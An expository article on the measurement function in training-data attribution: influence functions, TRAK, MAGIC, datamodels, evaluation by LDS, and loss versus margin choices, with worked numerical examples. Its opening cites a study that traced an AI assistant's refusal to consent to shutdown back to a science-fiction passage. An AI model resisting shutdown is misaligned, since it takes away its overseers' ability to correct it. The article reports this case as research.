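# Choosing the measurement function for training-data attribution

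## How a measurement function enters training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something a trained model does. People use it to find mislabelled or poisoned data, pick better data for the next model, trace outputs to their sources in copyright questions, and learn why a model behaved as it did. Its best-known tool, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017, and *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) reviews the many methods that have followed.

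Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) give a typical example in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They took a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, and searched the training data for the texts that contributed most to the refusal. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science fiction passage in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts had little to do with the subject and only shared words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing".

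Influence methods explain numbers, so the refusal must first be expressed as one. That number could be the probability of that exact reply, how much more likely the reply is than one that gives consent, or how often the model objects across a hundred such conversations. All of these are reasonable choices, and they can identify different training texts as influential. The measurement function, usually written φ, is the rule that turns a trained model into the number to be explained.

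### From data to one number

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Given a question with three possible answers, the network outputs three raw scores, called logits, such as 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of the results gives the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss measures how badly the network did on an example. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so it is 0.41 if the first answer is right and 2.41 if the third is. A language model does the same thing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a logit for every token in its vocabulary.

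Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss over the training examples, using the gradient of the loss. The gradient of a quantity (written ∇) lists the rate at which it changes with each parameter. Any quantity computed from the network that varies smoothly with θ has a gradient, including φ.

Now give each training example a weight: 1 for an ordinary example, 0 for one left out, 0.5 for one that counts half as much in the loss. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe what follows as a chain:

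weights w → training → parameters θ(w) → one number φ(θ(w))

The training step covers everything in the set-up besides the data weights, such as the architecture and the learning rate. Ilyas and Engstrom illustrate the chain with linear regression, where φ is the squared error on one test point and the chain has a closed-form formula. A large network has no such formula, so finding φ(θ(w)) exactly for a new w requires training again. Attribution studies how φ(θ(w)) changes when w changes, and nearly all of its methods are meant to work this out without retraining.

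Papers also call φ the observable, the attribution objective, the target function or the model output function. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses "model output function" for φ, but Ilyas and Engstrom use it for the whole mapping from w to the number.

### The influence formula

Suppose training finds the parameters that minimise the weighted sum of the losses, w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ). At the minimum the gradients of the examples cancel out. Raise the weight of example i a little and they no longer cancel, so the parameters shift until they do. The size of the shift depends on the curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss: where the loss surface is steep-sided the parameters barely move, and where it is flat they move a long way. Per unit of added weight the shift is −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. The slope of φ along that shift gives the influence score:

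scoreᵢ = dφ/dwᵢ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

With this sign convention, giving more weight to an example with a positive score increases φ. This makes an answer more likely if φ is the answer's log-probability, and less likely if φ is the loss on that answer. Removing an example reduces its weight from 1 to 0, so φ changes by roughly minus the score.

Published formulas often have the opposite sign from the one above. Deng and colleagues derive the effect of removal, as do Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, so their formulas have no minus sign. They also average the loss instead of summing it, which adds a factor of 1/n but doesn't change the ranking. Park and colleagues describe the effect of up-weighting but print the formula without its minus sign, though TRAK's actual scores have the sign used above.

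The measurement function φ enters the formula only through its gradient, ∇φ. The other factor, −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, is the response of the parameters to example i, and it depends only on the model and the data.

A made-up example illustrates the consequence. A model with two parameters is trained on three examples, A, B and C, and then asked for the capital of France. The loss has curvature 2 along the first parameter and 4 along the second, with no cross terms. The loss gradients are (−4, 0) for A, (−2, −12) for B and (6, 12) for C, which sum to zero, as they should. The logit for "Paris" has gradient (1, 0) and the logit for "Lyon" has gradient (0, 1).

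| Example | Shift in parameters per unit of weight | Score when φ = logit of "Paris" | Score when φ = logit of "Lyon" | Score when φ = "Paris" minus "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| C | (−3, −3) | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The columns use different choices of φ, with no retraining between them. B supports "Paris" when φ is the logit of "Paris", but it is the strongest opponent when φ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Lyon", because B raises the "Lyon" logit even more. C has the largest or joint-largest effect on each logit alone but no effect on their difference.

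Changing φ changes the ranking only if it changes the direction of φ's gradient. An answer's log-probability increases with its probability, so for a single query the two gradients are parallel and the rankings are identical. The rankings can differ when scores are summed over several queries, because switching between probability and log-probability multiplies each query's scores by a different factor. The formula is also linear in φ, so the scores for a sum or average of measurements are the sum or average of their scores. The last column of the table shows this for a difference.

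Real models show the same effect, but not for every kind of sentence. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", and then by that influence minus the influence on its incorrect twin, "The boy hurt herself". They rescaled every gradient to unit length, so the subtraction is only roughly a difference of two measurements. The two rankings agreed fairly closely for facts, for "there are few cars" constructions and for the word order of questions. For reflexive pronouns, and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, the contrast with the incorrect sentence was essential. They trained with a single random seed, so the exact dividing line may not hold up.

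φ is also not the only choice that reorders a list. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides each score by the size of the training example's gradient, so that examples with large gradients do not dominate. Sindlinger and colleagues found a side effect of their own rescaling. When they traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, on the pattern of "Buenos Aires, October 23." In so short a text, one mention of a name makes up most of the gradient.

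### Methods that need a gradient, and methods that do not

The formula contains ∇φ, so φ has to be differentiable. *Concept Influence* (2026) states this requirement and gives the summed loss over a test set as one φ that meets it. The curvature matrix H is the hard part to compute. For a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, H has about 16 quadrillion entries, so the matrix is too large to store or invert.

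The EK-FAC approximation made the calculation feasible for large models. It treats each layer separately, as if parameters in different layers did not interact. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs, which splits one enormous matrix into two small ones. It then corrects the scale of the result along each of the main directions. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They note that influence functions in neural networks match actual retraining poorly and are better understood as estimating a more local change, in which the model does worse on the removed example while its parameters and other predictions stay close to where they were.

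In practice, one first computes H⁻¹∇φ for each query, then takes its dot product with the gradient of each candidate training example. The training gradients don't depend on φ, so if they are stored, trying a second φ on the same model only requires recomputing H⁻¹∇φ and the dot products. Otherwise, it also requires another pass over the data to recompute the gradients.

TRAK estimates the same kind of score with less computation. It replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters and compresses all gradients with a random projection. It then applies a known formula for logistic regression, averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Its measurement function φ is the log-odds margin, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the right answer, because the training loss is exactly the logistic loss of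 that margin.

MAGIC differentiates backwards through every training step instead of approximating H. φ again enters as a gradient, evaluated at the final parameters, where the backward pass begins. Each φ needs its own backward pass through all of training, which takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. To handle many queries, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) gives each query its own differentiable φ and combines them into one vector-valued function of the same data weights.

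Other methods, of which datamodels are the standard example, don't use ∇φ. To compute datamodels, one trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and records φ for each model. One then fits a linear regression that predicts φ from which examples were in the subset, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The coefficients are the scores. Because the regression only needs the value of φ, φ can be any number, including a yes-or-no verdict or a grade from a human reader. Once the models are trained, a new φ requires only evaluating them again and fitting a new regression. But Park and colleagues put the requirement at tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, which rules the method out for large models. They found TRAK about as effective as datamodels on an image task and a language task, and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

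BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, has no φ. Researchers use it as a baseline because it takes little compute and is hard to beat. In the experiments of Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, while the best influence method reached 30%, because BM25 can match words like "himself" and "herself" directly. On facts, BM25 did worse than the influence methods in the contrastive ranking. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the two country names, so any sentence that mentions France ranks high.

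### Checking a ranking

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) evaluates how well attribution scores predict the results of retraining. One trains a model on each of several random subsets of the training data and measures φ for each model. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, so it is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if the scores don't predict the order.

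In the made-up case, with the logit of "Paris" as φ, the scores predict 3 for the subset {A, B}, −1 for {A, C} and −2 for {B, C}. Suppose retraining gives logits of 2.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The scores rank the best subset correctly but swap the other two, so the LDS is 0.5. A serious test uses far more subsets. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. For influence functions with an improved inverse of H, Wang and colleagues report an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, which often rose to 0.6 when they averaged scores over several trained models. Their φ was the correct-class margin for classification and the absolute error for regression.

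The retraining test is cruder. It removes the highest-ranked examples (or keeps only those), retrains the model, and measures how much φ changes, usually compared with removing the same number of random examples. A variant counts how many top examples must be removed before the model's prediction flips. LDS and the retraining test can disagree because training on a random half of the data changes φ through the sum of many small effects, whereas the retraining test depends only on the top of the list, which is also the part a person reads.

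Either check can use φ or the behaviour the user cares about, and these may differ. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) chose 5,000 images whose removal from an image dataset was predicted to lower validation loss, then retrained models without them. Accuracy on test images went up, so the loss was a usable proxy in that case. If accuracy hadn't changed, either the scores might have predicted the loss badly or the loss might have been a bad proxy for accuracy. Measuring the loss after retraining as well would distinguish these explanations. A high LDS alone wouldn't, since it shows only that the method predicts φ, not that φ is a good proxy for the behaviour.

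Before scoring anything, Sindlinger and colleagues ran a different check. They trained models without the sentences that carried a given property and tested whether the behaviour disappeared. For words like "anymore", accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For facts, the behaviour mostly remained. On facts with enough support in the training text, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%, and the full model got right just 52 facts that the filtered model got wrong. They compared methods only on cases where the behaviour disappeared. This is sensible, because if a behaviour survives the removal of its supposed source, a ranking that fails to find that source is not mistaken.

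### The same data, a different run

Two training runs on the same data give different values of φ because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore split the error of any attribution method into two parts. The first is the gap between the method's prediction and the average of φ over training runs, which a better method can shrink. The second is the variation of φ around that average, which no method can attribute to the data.

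Removing a single example changes φ much less than the randomness between training runs does. Suppose φ varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and removing one example shifts its average by 0.001. It then takes 180,000 runs with the example and as many without it to bring the standard error of the comparison down to the size of the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this to explain why influence functions often show almost no correlation with real leave-one-out retraining. In their experiment, influence estimates had almost no correlation with the results of individual runs but were clearly correlated with averages over many runs. Removing groups of examples has larger effects, which is one reason LDS removes half the data at a time.

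Researchers usually average φ, or the scores, over several random seeds, and LDS computed with such averages tests predictions of the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and study how training data changes the whole distribution of φ over runs. Removing an example can shift the mean of φ, widen its spread, or both. In one small regression task, removing the example that changed the distribution most shifted the mean only modestly but made the retrained models far less certain. A different example moved the mean most. Choosing a measurement therefore includes choosing whether to compare means, variances, or the full distributions with and without the example, using a distance between them.

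Averaging over seeds is suited to studying a training recipe, but sometimes the goal is to study one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom do this by fixing all the randomness in training. When they dropped random 1% subsets of an image dataset, MAGIC's predictions of the test loss had an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods, though its LDS fell as they removed more data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues object to fixed seeds on practical grounds, because a tiny change to the dataset can move every later example to a different training step and may lead to a very different model. In their pruning experiment, scores averaged over ten seeds gave larger gains than scores from each single model. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because MAGIC differentiates through the actual run, whereas ordinary influence functions are computed only around its endpoint. MAGIC also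 requires training procedures smooth enough for small changes in the weights to have predictable effects.

### Which number for which question

Deng and colleagues observe that attribution methods typically work with any choice of measurement function φ. The user has to choose φ based on the question they want to answer.

- Why did the model give this label, or why did it miss the right one? φ scores the label it chose in the one case and the true label in the other.
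- How firmly does the model hold an answer? Loss, log-probability and logit margin are different scales for this.
- Why did the model write this text? φ is the log-probability of the text, as a whole or token by token.
- Why this answer and not that one? φ subtracts the score of one answer from the score of the other.
- Where does the content of a text come from, whatever its wording? φ has to respond to the meaning more than to the particular words.
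- Which images shaped a generated image? For most image generators the exact probability is out of reach, and φ is a substitute such as the training loss on the image.
- Which data made the outputs good or bad? φ is accuracy, a judge's score or a reward, and often has no usable gradient.
- Why does the model tend to flatter, or to give harmful advice? φ averages over many prompts.
- Did the data teach the model to reason, or only to reach this answer? φ can score the reasoning trace, the final answer, or both.

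## Explaining what the model predicted or why it was wrong

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2018) describes an image classifier that labels an antelope as a deer. One can ask which training images led it to predict "deer", using the log-probability of "deer" as φ, or which ones led it to miss "antelope", using the loss on the true label, "antelope", as φ. If the model had predicted "antelope", the two choices of φ would give the same scores with opposite signs, because the loss is minus the log-probability of the true label.

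### Four training examples, two rankings

A model choosing among three answers gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. It outputs A, but the correct answer is B. Giving any one of four training examples one more unit of weight changes the three logits for this query, and each example changes them differently. Example 1 raises the logit of A by 1, and example 2 lowers the logit of B by 1.

For small pushes, log p(A) rises by 0.4 (1 minus the probability of A) per unit added to A's logit and falls by 0.3 and 0.1 per unit added to the logits of B and C. The loss on B changes by 0.6, −0.7 and 0.1 per unit added to the logits of A, B and C. Each entry in the two middle columns below is the sum of the pushes multiplied by these rates. In example 4, the entries are 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 for log p(A) and 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 for the loss on B. The last column gives the exact probabilities after the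 full push.

| Example | Push on the logits of A, B, C | Change in log p(A) | Change in the loss on B | Probabilities of A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.74, 0.14, 0.12 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.51, 0.26, 0.23 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 |

Example 1 contributed most to the answer A, and example 2 contributed most to the error. Example 3 raises the probability of C and lowers those of A and B, so it works against the answer A but still adds to the loss on B. Example 4 raises the probabilities of A and B and lowers that of C, so it supports the wrong answer, A, but also makes the right answer, B, more likely.

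This matters to a developer who wants to repair the model. Removing example 4 because it supports A would make A less likely, but it would make B less likely too, and the loss would go up. For someone who only wants to know why the answer came out as A, example 4 belongs on the list. (The two middle columns add up to the change in A's logit minus B's, a contrastive measurement on which examples 1 and 2 tie and the other two score zero.)

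With only two classes, both measurements rank the training examples identically. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising p(A) lowers p(B) by the same amount, and both measurements depend only on the gap between the two logits. If p(A) is 0.6, a small increase in the gap raises log p(A) by 0.4 times that increase and the loss on B by 0.6 times. Every example's score for the loss is therefore 1.5 times its score for log p(A).

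Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, extend this to tasks with a few classes, where they consider the difference small. It may often be small, but example 4 shows that three classes are enough to flip a sign. They make a stronger point about text generation, where making a wrong output less likely does not ensure that the right one becomes more likely, because a language model chooses from many thousands of tokens at every step. Ladhak and colleagues trained a summariser on news articles after changing "England" to "China" in some of the reference summaries. If an article is about a match between England and Norway, a change that lowers the probability of "China" could favour "Norway" as easily as "England".

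### How Koh and Liang used the test loss

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used one measurement, the loss on a test case with its true label, both to explain correct predictions and to debug wrong ones. To explain a correct prediction, it used a picture of a fish that two classifiers got right. Both classifiers were trained to tell fish from dogs on 900 images of each. One was a support vector machine that compared raw pixels, and the other was Inception, a large pretrained network with only its last layer retrained.

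For the support vector machine, training images had less influence the farther they were from the test image in pixel space. Among the nearby images, those of fish mostly lowered the test loss and those of dogs mostly raised it. Distance mattered much less for Inception, and some of the training images that helped it most were of dogs. Both classifiers correctly predicted "fish", so the influences on the loss for that label also explain the prediction once their signs are reversed.

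Koh and Liang deliberately created a fault to debug. They used logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, based on 127 features per patient. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those returned. Koh and Liang removed the records of 20 children who did not return, so that three of the remaining four did. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

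They picked one of these children at random and scored every training patient by the effect on that child's loss. The four children left in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who returned to hospital raised the loss, and the one who didn't lowered it. This pattern was not apparent from the model's coefficients, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a child.

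Using the log-probability of the model's own answer as φ would have ranked the patients identically, because the task has only two outcomes. With more outcomes, the choice of φ could have mattered, since the prediction was wrong.

To check the formula against retraining, Koh and Liang used a handwritten digit that a ten-class model misread. They removed influential training examples one at a time and measured the loss on the true digit. Predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression and had a correlation of 0.86 for a convolutional network that had not fully converged. This was an easy test, because the network had just 2,616 parameters and each retraining started from the already trained model. It also covered only the loss on the true digit, so the probability of the digit the model chose would need its own check.

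### Which label later work explains

Later papers differ in which label they score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the loss on the label the model predicted. A positive score means that removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction. *AIDE* (2024) uses the loss on a labeled test case and describes examples that lower this loss as supporting the prediction. If that label is the true one, this description is reliable only when the model is right, because when the model is wrong, examples that lower the loss on the true label often work against the prediction.

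*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. At each of several saved checkpoints, TracIn takes the dot product of the loss gradients for a training example and the test case, then sums the results, weighted by the learning rate. The paper calls training examples that lower the test loss proponents and those that raise it opponents. It avoids "helpful" and "harmful" because the test label may be wrong.

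Pruthi and colleagues also point out that representer points, the method behind the antelope case, explain a class's score rather than the loss. They say the two sets of terms are reversed on a misclassified case, so an example that excites the prediction is an opponent. This is right for two classes, but in the three-class case above, example 4 is an exception because it raises the logit of the wrong answer and still lowers the loss on the right one.

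Representer points make it easy to switch between the two questions. The method writes the logit of any class as a sum with one term per training example. Each term multiplies the similarity between the training example's last-layer features and the test case's by a weight that reflects how strongly the example's loss still pushes that class's logit up or down at the end of training. The decomposition requires a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights, and training must have reached a stationary point. One can therefore decompose the logit of "deer" to see which training examples raised it, or the logit of "antelope" to see which ones lowered it.

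Yeh and colleagues looked at the training images that worked most strongly against the correct label. They found that the dataset contained many images of an antelope with another animal, labelled as the other animal. A list of the images that favour "deer" might not have included any of these.

### Influential examples that explain little

Even with the right φ, the most influential training examples can explain a prediction poorly. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found that the examples with the most influence on a test loss are often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same ones come up for many test cases. They listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, and the model gave these images an average probability of 0.511.

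Barshan and colleagues then divided each score by the size of the training example's overall effect on the model. The lists now contained about 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928. The researchers consider the original lists useful to someone debugging the model and the adjusted lists better for an end user who wants a reason.

The adjustment has a drawback that follows from its design. When Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for a test digit and retrained, the model changed about ten times less if the example came from the adjusted list than if it came from the unadjusted one.

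In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) explained the model's predicted label and checked whether the top training example belonged to the same class. It did in 37% of cases with influence functions, and in 99.6% with the cosine similarity between loss gradients, which ignores the gradients' lengths and the curvature H. Hanawa and colleagues treat a matching class as a minimum requirement, since people may stop trusting a model whose predictions come with reasons that look illogical.

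That tests how plausible an explanation looks. Koh and Liang's dog images, which helped Inception classify a fish correctly, would fail it. A retraining test can check whether such an image really matters to the prediction.

### The influence of an example on its own loss

The outliers that spoil an explanation are useful to someone cleaning a dataset. To find mislabelled training data, Koh and Liang needed no test case at all. They made φ the loss on the training example itself:

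scoreᵢᵢ = −∇ℓᵢᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

At a minimum of the training loss, an example's influence on its own loss is never positive, because giving the example more weight cannot raise that loss. The absolute value of this influence is the example's self-influence. In the made-up model from the previous section, training examples A, B and C have self-influences of 8, 38 and 54.

Self-influence approximates how much the loss on a training example would rise if the model were trained without it. The rise is small for a typical spam email, because many similar emails support the same label, but large for an ordinary email marked as spam by mistake, because nothing else in the data supports that label.

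Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails and simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects the wrong labels. Checking in this order repaired the dataset faster than checking in order of highest training loss or at random.

The experiment has become a standard test of attribution methods, and its results depend heavily on which method computes self-influence. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels to the incorrect class that a trained model rated most likely. With all three methods restricted to the last layer, the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. On handwritten digits with 20% wrong labels, *f-INE* (2025), a method that allows for randomness in training, did about as well as TracIn. It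 beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%.

*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports that influence functions did much worse on a subset of CIFAR-10, where a person would have had to check 75% of the images to find 80% of the wrong labels. Its explanation is that self-influence, as influence functions and TracIn compute it, amounts to the size of the example's gradient. The paper's alternative trains the model further on the images being checked and compares their loss before and after. A correctly labelled image usually has similar images with the same label in the data, so its loss changes less. With this method, checking the first 300 images found over 80% of the wrong labels.

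It is also sensible to try sorting examples by training loss before computing self-influence, which may not be worth computing when the loss is already available and takes almost no extra computation. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) includes sorting by loss as a "simple but effective" baseline. However, Koh and Liang found self-influence better than training loss on spam, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) argues that self-influence has a firmer theoretical basis.

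The same work on decision trees also scores the training data with a different φ, the total loss on a validation set, and checks the examples that raise this loss most. This method finds labels that hurt other predictions, whereas self-influence finds labels that the rest of the data doesn't support. It requires a validation set with reliable labels.

A rare but correct example can have as high a self-influence as a mislabelled one, so a person still has to check the label. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) says that researchers use the score both to detect mislabelled examples and to pick out important ones when they shrink a dataset. Correcting some wrong labels also helps more than correcting others. In a test on photographs of cars and horses with 40% of the labels flipped, representer points found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, but correcting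 the ones they found gave higher test accuracy.

### Missing answers and vanishing gradients

Self-influence uses the label that comes with the training example, even if that label is wrong. Computing the loss on a test case requires a correct answer, which benchmarks supply. For GPT-2, Wang and colleagues use the training loss, with the actual next token of a text as the correct answer. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts and asked a question about each one that has a single known answer token.

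When there is a reference text, attribution can predict the loss on it very accurately. Ilyas and Engstrom repeated their image experiment with Gemma-2B, a language model, and MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.97.

Summaries and replies to open questions have no single right answer. Ladhak and colleagues therefore have people edit the model's faulty output as little as possible until it is correct, and then use the edited version as the right answer. Without such a correction, one can still measure the log-probability of the model's own text. This can identify the training examples that made the text likely, but these may differ from the ones that kept the model from producing a better text.

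The loss is also a weak signal on cases that the model confidently gets right. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right answer, so the gradient is close to zero at p = 0.999. Pruthi and colleagues found the same problem with late checkpoints, which have small loss gradients. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did.

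On confident errors, the problem affects only the log-probability of the model's own answer, not the loss on the right answer. If a two-class model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, the corresponding factor is 0.99 for the loss and 0.01 for the log-probability. Both measurements rank the training examples identically for that case, but their scores differ by a factor of 99. When scores are summed over many test cases, confident errors therefore contribute much more to the total under the loss than under the log-probability.

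## Loss, log-probability and logit margin

Loss and log-probability differ only in sign. Attribution work also uses two margins, which measure a model's confidence in an answer on a different scale from log-probability. TRAK's log-odds margin is log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of the answer. The runner-up margin is the answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers. If a model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then A has a log-probability of −0.51, a log-odds margin of 0.41 and a runner-up margin of 0.69.

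A log-probability cannot rise above 0, whereas both margins can grow without limit. This difference often doesn't change the ranking for a question about one answer, but it matters a lot when someone adds up scores, fits a regression or predicts a large change.

### The factor 1 − p

Write f for the log-odds margin, so that f = log p − log(1−p). The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, and the gradient of −log(1−p) is ∇p/(1−p). Adding them gives

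∇f = ∇p/p + ∇p/(1−p) = ∇p / (p(1−p))

Multiplying both sides by 1−p leaves ∇p/p on the right, which is the gradient of log p:

∇log p = (1−p) ∇f

Reversing the signs shows that the gradient of the loss (the cross-entropy) is 1−p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, so the two gradients point in the same direction but have different lengths.

Yu and colleagues derive the same result one logit at a time. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and its only two competitors have 0.008 and 0.002. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three logits are −0.01, 0.008 and 0.002, and those of the negative log-odds are −1, 0.8 and 0.2. For the negative log-odds, the derivative for the right token is always −1 and the derivatives for the competitors always add up to 1, so the length of the gradient lies between 1 and about 1.41. The gradient of the loss has no such lower limit.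 These limits apply only to the gradient with respect to the logits, so the gradient with respect to the parameters can still be small if the parameters barely affect the logits.

The next table gives the length of each gradient as a multiple of the log-odds gradient. The last row follows from ∇p = p(1−p)∇f.

| Measurement | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
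| Log-probability or loss | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Probability | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

Under the loss, a token predicted with probability 0.5 has 50 times the weight of one predicted with probability 0.99, while under the log-odds the two have the same weight. On a confident mistake, where p is close to 0, the loss and the log-odds are nearly interchangeable.

### One query and one answer token

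With one trained model, one query and one answer token, 1 − p is the same for every training example. Switching from the log-probability to the log-odds margin divides every score by this number, so the ranking stays the same. The probability also gives this ranking. For the four training examples scored earlier on log p(A), dividing 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 by 1 − 0.6 gives 1, 0.75, −0.25 and 0.25, in the same order.

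For such a question, the algebra guarantees that replacing the loss with the log-odds gives the same list, so the agreement is not evidence that the list is robust. The same holds for any other φ that depends only on p and always rises with it.

The guarantee covers only one set of parameters. TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints, and the answer's probability p changes between them. If p rises from 0.3 at an early checkpoint to 0.99 at the last, the loss weights the two checkpoints by 0.7 and 0.01, while the log-odds weights them equally. Switching from the loss to the log-odds can therefore move a training example that mattered late in training up the list for a single query. Averaging scores over several trained models can change the ranking in the same way if the models differ in confidence.

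### Adding up tokens or queries

When φ is a sum of log-probabilities over several tokens or queries, each term has its own factor of 1−p. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly, the first with p = 0.99 and the second with p = 0.5. Training example X raises only the log-odds of the first answer, by 1, and training example Y raises only the log-odds of the second, by 0.1. If φ is the sum of the log-odds, X scores 1 and Y scores 0.1. If φ is the sum of the log-probabilities, X scores 0.01 and Y scores 0.05, so Y ranks higher.

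Which ranking is better depends on what the user wants to know. The loss on the first answer is already 0.010, and raising the answer's log-odds by 1 lowers the loss only to 0.004. X is therefore nearly useless to a developer who wants to reduce the total test loss, and the loss is right to rank it low. But if the user wants to know where the model learned its answers, X is the most important example in the data, and the loss ranks it low because the model learned that answer well.

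Park and colleagues defined φ as the sum of the masked tokens' log-odds when they traced facts in a language model that fills in masked words. Every masked token therefore starts with the same weight, however confident the model is about it.

### Why the runner-up margin is different

The runner-up margin can change the ranking even for one query and one answer token, because its gradient points in a different direction from that of the log-odds margin. The log-odds margin's gradient includes every competing token, weighted by its share of the remaining probability, which for answer A above is 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. The runner-up margin's gradient gives B a weight of 1 and ignores C.

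Suppose one training example lowers the logit of C by 2 and another lowers the logit of B by 0.5. They score 0.5 and 0.375 on the log-odds margin of A, but 0 and 0.5 on the runner-up margin, so their ranking reverses. The example that lowered C should be part of an answer to "why is the model sure of A?" but not of an answer to "why did the model pick A over B?"

With two classes, the two margins are identical. With more, the runner-up margin is always larger, by up to the logarithm of the number of competitors (2.2 for ten classes, 6.9 for a thousand). The gap is small when one competitor holds nearly all the remaining probability, as when an image classifier puts almost all its probability on "cat" and "dog". It is large when the remaining probability is spread over many options, as is common in next-word prediction.

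The clear advantage of the runner-up margin is that it is positive exactly when the model's top answer is right, while the log-odds margin is positive only if p is above 0.5. For example, a model that gives the right class a probability of 0.45 and the others 0.3 and 0.25 classifies the example correctly, with a runner-up margin of 0.41 and a log-odds margin of −0.20. However, the runner-up class can change from one model to the next, and the gradient of the margin jumps when it does, whereas the log-odds margin changes smoothly.

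### Predicting a large change

Influence scores are slopes, so they forecast a large change in φ well only if φ is linear over that whole range. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, and removing each group of similar training examples lowers the log-odds by 1. The forecast for the log-odds is exact. The forecast for the loss uses only the initial slope, so it predicts the same increase of about 0.01 for every group removed.

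| Groups removed | Log-odds margin | Probability | Actual loss | Loss forecast from the initial slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

After five groups are removed, the forecast from the loss still implies a probability of 0.94, while the model's actual probability has dropped to 0.40. Both forecasts use the same gradient direction and rank the groups identically, but the loss forecast gets the size of the change wrong. This error matters to a user who wants to know how many examples to remove before the answer changes, but not to one who only wants a list of examples to read.

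The example assumes that the log-odds respond linearly to the data. Whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question, and the possibility that they do is the main reason datamodels and TRAK use margins.

### Why datamodels use the runner-up margin

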